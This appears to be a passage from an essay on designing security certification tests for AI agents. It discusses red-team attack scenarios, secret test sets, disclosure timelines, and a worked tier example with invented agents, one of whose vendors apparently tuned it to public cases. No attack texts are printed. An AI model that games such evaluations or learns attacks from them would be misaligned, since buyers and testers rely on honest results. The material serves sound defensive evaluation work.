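Spending equal hours attacking each product doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. People who have spent years attacking one vendor's models may find its weaknesses faster, and an automated attacker may have been trained on only one family of models. The tester can reduce this bias by using several teams and publishing what each had worked on before. The equal-hours rule is probably the most expensive, because attackers have to start again for every product and configuration.

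### Secret cases and public ones

The score should come from secret test cases, so that vendors gain more from general hardening than from patching known attacks. A smaller public set lets outsiders check the tester's methods and rerun part of the test. If the tester draws both sets at random from the same pool, a much better result on the public cases than on the secret ones suggests that the vendor tuned its agent to the public cases.

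Vendors' servers receive the secret cases during the test, so the tester should use each case in only one round and then publish it. But writing hundreds of new scenarios for every round is expensive, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable unless some reference agent takes both tests.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to reproduce. Until the tester publishes the cases, outsiders have to trust that it didn't drop the ones a favoured vendor failed. The tester can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret set before testing starts. The hash is a short code calculated from the files. It reveals nothing useful about them but would change if anyone edited a single case. A second lab could also rerun a sample of the cases under a confidentiality agreement. Neither step guarantees that anyone can replicate the test exactly later, because the vendor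 may have withdrawn the tested version.

### Usefulness, retests and tiers

To get a security rating, an agent should have to complete a minimum share of harmless tasks with the same settings it had during the attacks. Some of these tasks should look suspicious, as AMTSO recommends for false alarm tests. Any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and a bank might prefer a very cautious agent that falls below it, so the tester should publish the attack results even for agents that miss it.

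A rating should expire when the vendor changes the model, the harness or an important safeguard, and after a few months even if nothing changes. Retests cost money. Each one also gives the vendor another chance to pass by luck, so the tester has to publish every result and can't let vendors withdraw after seeing theirs. Some antivirus tests are more lenient. AV-Comparatives (2026) publicly listed only the products that earned certification in its 2026 test of intrusion detection. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 Consumer* (2025) covered only vendors confident enough to take part, and the other vendors in the lab's main test series opted out.

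Small differences between agents are often due to chance, so the tester should publish tiers rather than ranks. A tier can also require a minimum score in each area. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes a test in which three of seven firewalls stopped most attacks but received a "Caution" rating because they failed badly against techniques for disguising an attack. A good average could have hidden that weakness. However, tiers can separate two almost identical agents, and they give vendors little reason to improve an agent that is safely inside the top tier.

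### Publishing flaws safely

Every successful attack reveals a flaw that criminals could use. SecureIQLab tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before making the flaw public, because publishing it immediately would put customers in danger until the vendor repaired it. The tester still needs to publish the flaw eventually, because outsiders can't otherwise check the result.

The tester should finalize the scores before telling vendors about the flaws, so that a quick patch can't change the result. It can then publish the tiers on schedule and withhold the attack texts until vendors have fixed the flaws or a deadline has passed, perhaps 90 days later. Because attacks often work on several vendors' agents, the tester should notify all the affected vendors on the same day. Even without the attack texts, criminals can still use a low tier to choose which agent to try first.

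### Three agents, from raw counts to tiers

Suppose a tester compares three invented agents, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The tester writes 420 scenarios, publishes a random 100 some months before the test and keeps the other 320 secret. The program that obeys every instruction shows that 14 of the secret scenarios don't work, and service failures spoil six more. The tester removes these 20 for all three agents, which leaves 300.

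The attackers get 60 hours for each agent in each configuration, then ten scored attempts per scenario. An agent loses a scenario if any of the ten succeeds. Against Alder with default settings, 81 of 3,000 attempts succeed (2.7%), and Alder loses 27 of 300 scenarios (9%).

The tester announced the tier rules in advance. Agents that complete less than 60% of harmless tasks get no tier. For the rest, the tester calculates a 95% upper limit for each loss rate. Tier 1 requires a limit below 5%, Tier 2 requires a limit below 10%, and all other agents go in Tier 3.

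| Agent and settings | Secret scenarios lost, out of 300 | 95% upper limit | Harmless tasks completed, out of 200 | Published tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, default | 27 (9%) | 12.2% | 164 (82%) | 3 |
| Alder, hardened | 6 (2%) | 3.9% | 150 (75%) | 1 |
| Birch, default | 12 (4%) | 6.4% | 158 (79%) | 2 |
| Birch, hardened | 9 (3%) | 5.2% | 152 (76%) | 2 |
| Cedar, default | 3 (1%) | 2.6% | 146 (73%) | 1 |
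| Cedar, hardened | 0 (0%) | 1.0% | 96 (48%) | None |

A ranking by losses alone would put hardened Cedar first, although it finishes fewer than half of its tasks. Cedar is the better choice for a small company that never changes the default settings. A company with security staff could also consider hardened Alder, which is in the same tier and completes about as many tasks.

With default settings, Alder and Cedar each lost one of the 100 public scenarios, and Birch lost four. Alder's loss rate was eight points higher on the secret scenarios than on the public ones, with a margin of error of about four points. Birch and Cedar each had the same rate on both sets, so the secret scenarios don't seem to have been harder in general, and Alder's vendor had probably tuned it to the public ones.

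Hardened Birch shows the problem with tier boundaries. It had nine losses and would have reached Tier 1 with eight, and its one-point difference from hardened Alder is well within the margin of error. The tester should print the counts next to the tiers so that buyers can see how close the results are. The upper limits would also be too low if one trick caused most of an agent's losses.

The test takes 22,200 scored runs: 18,000 on secret scenarios, 3,000 on public ones and 1,200 on harmless tasks. If each run costs $1 and attackers are paid $150 per hour, the runs would cost $22,200 and the 360 hours of attack development would cost $54,000. Writing the scenarios and checking disputed results would cost extra.

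The rule about publishing every result also makes it harder for a vendor to reach Tier 1 by retaking the test. An agent that truly loses 5% of scenarios has only about a 3% chance of losing eight or fewer out of 300 and reaching Tier 1 by luck. If its vendor could take the test ten times in private and publish only the best result, the chance would be about 29%.
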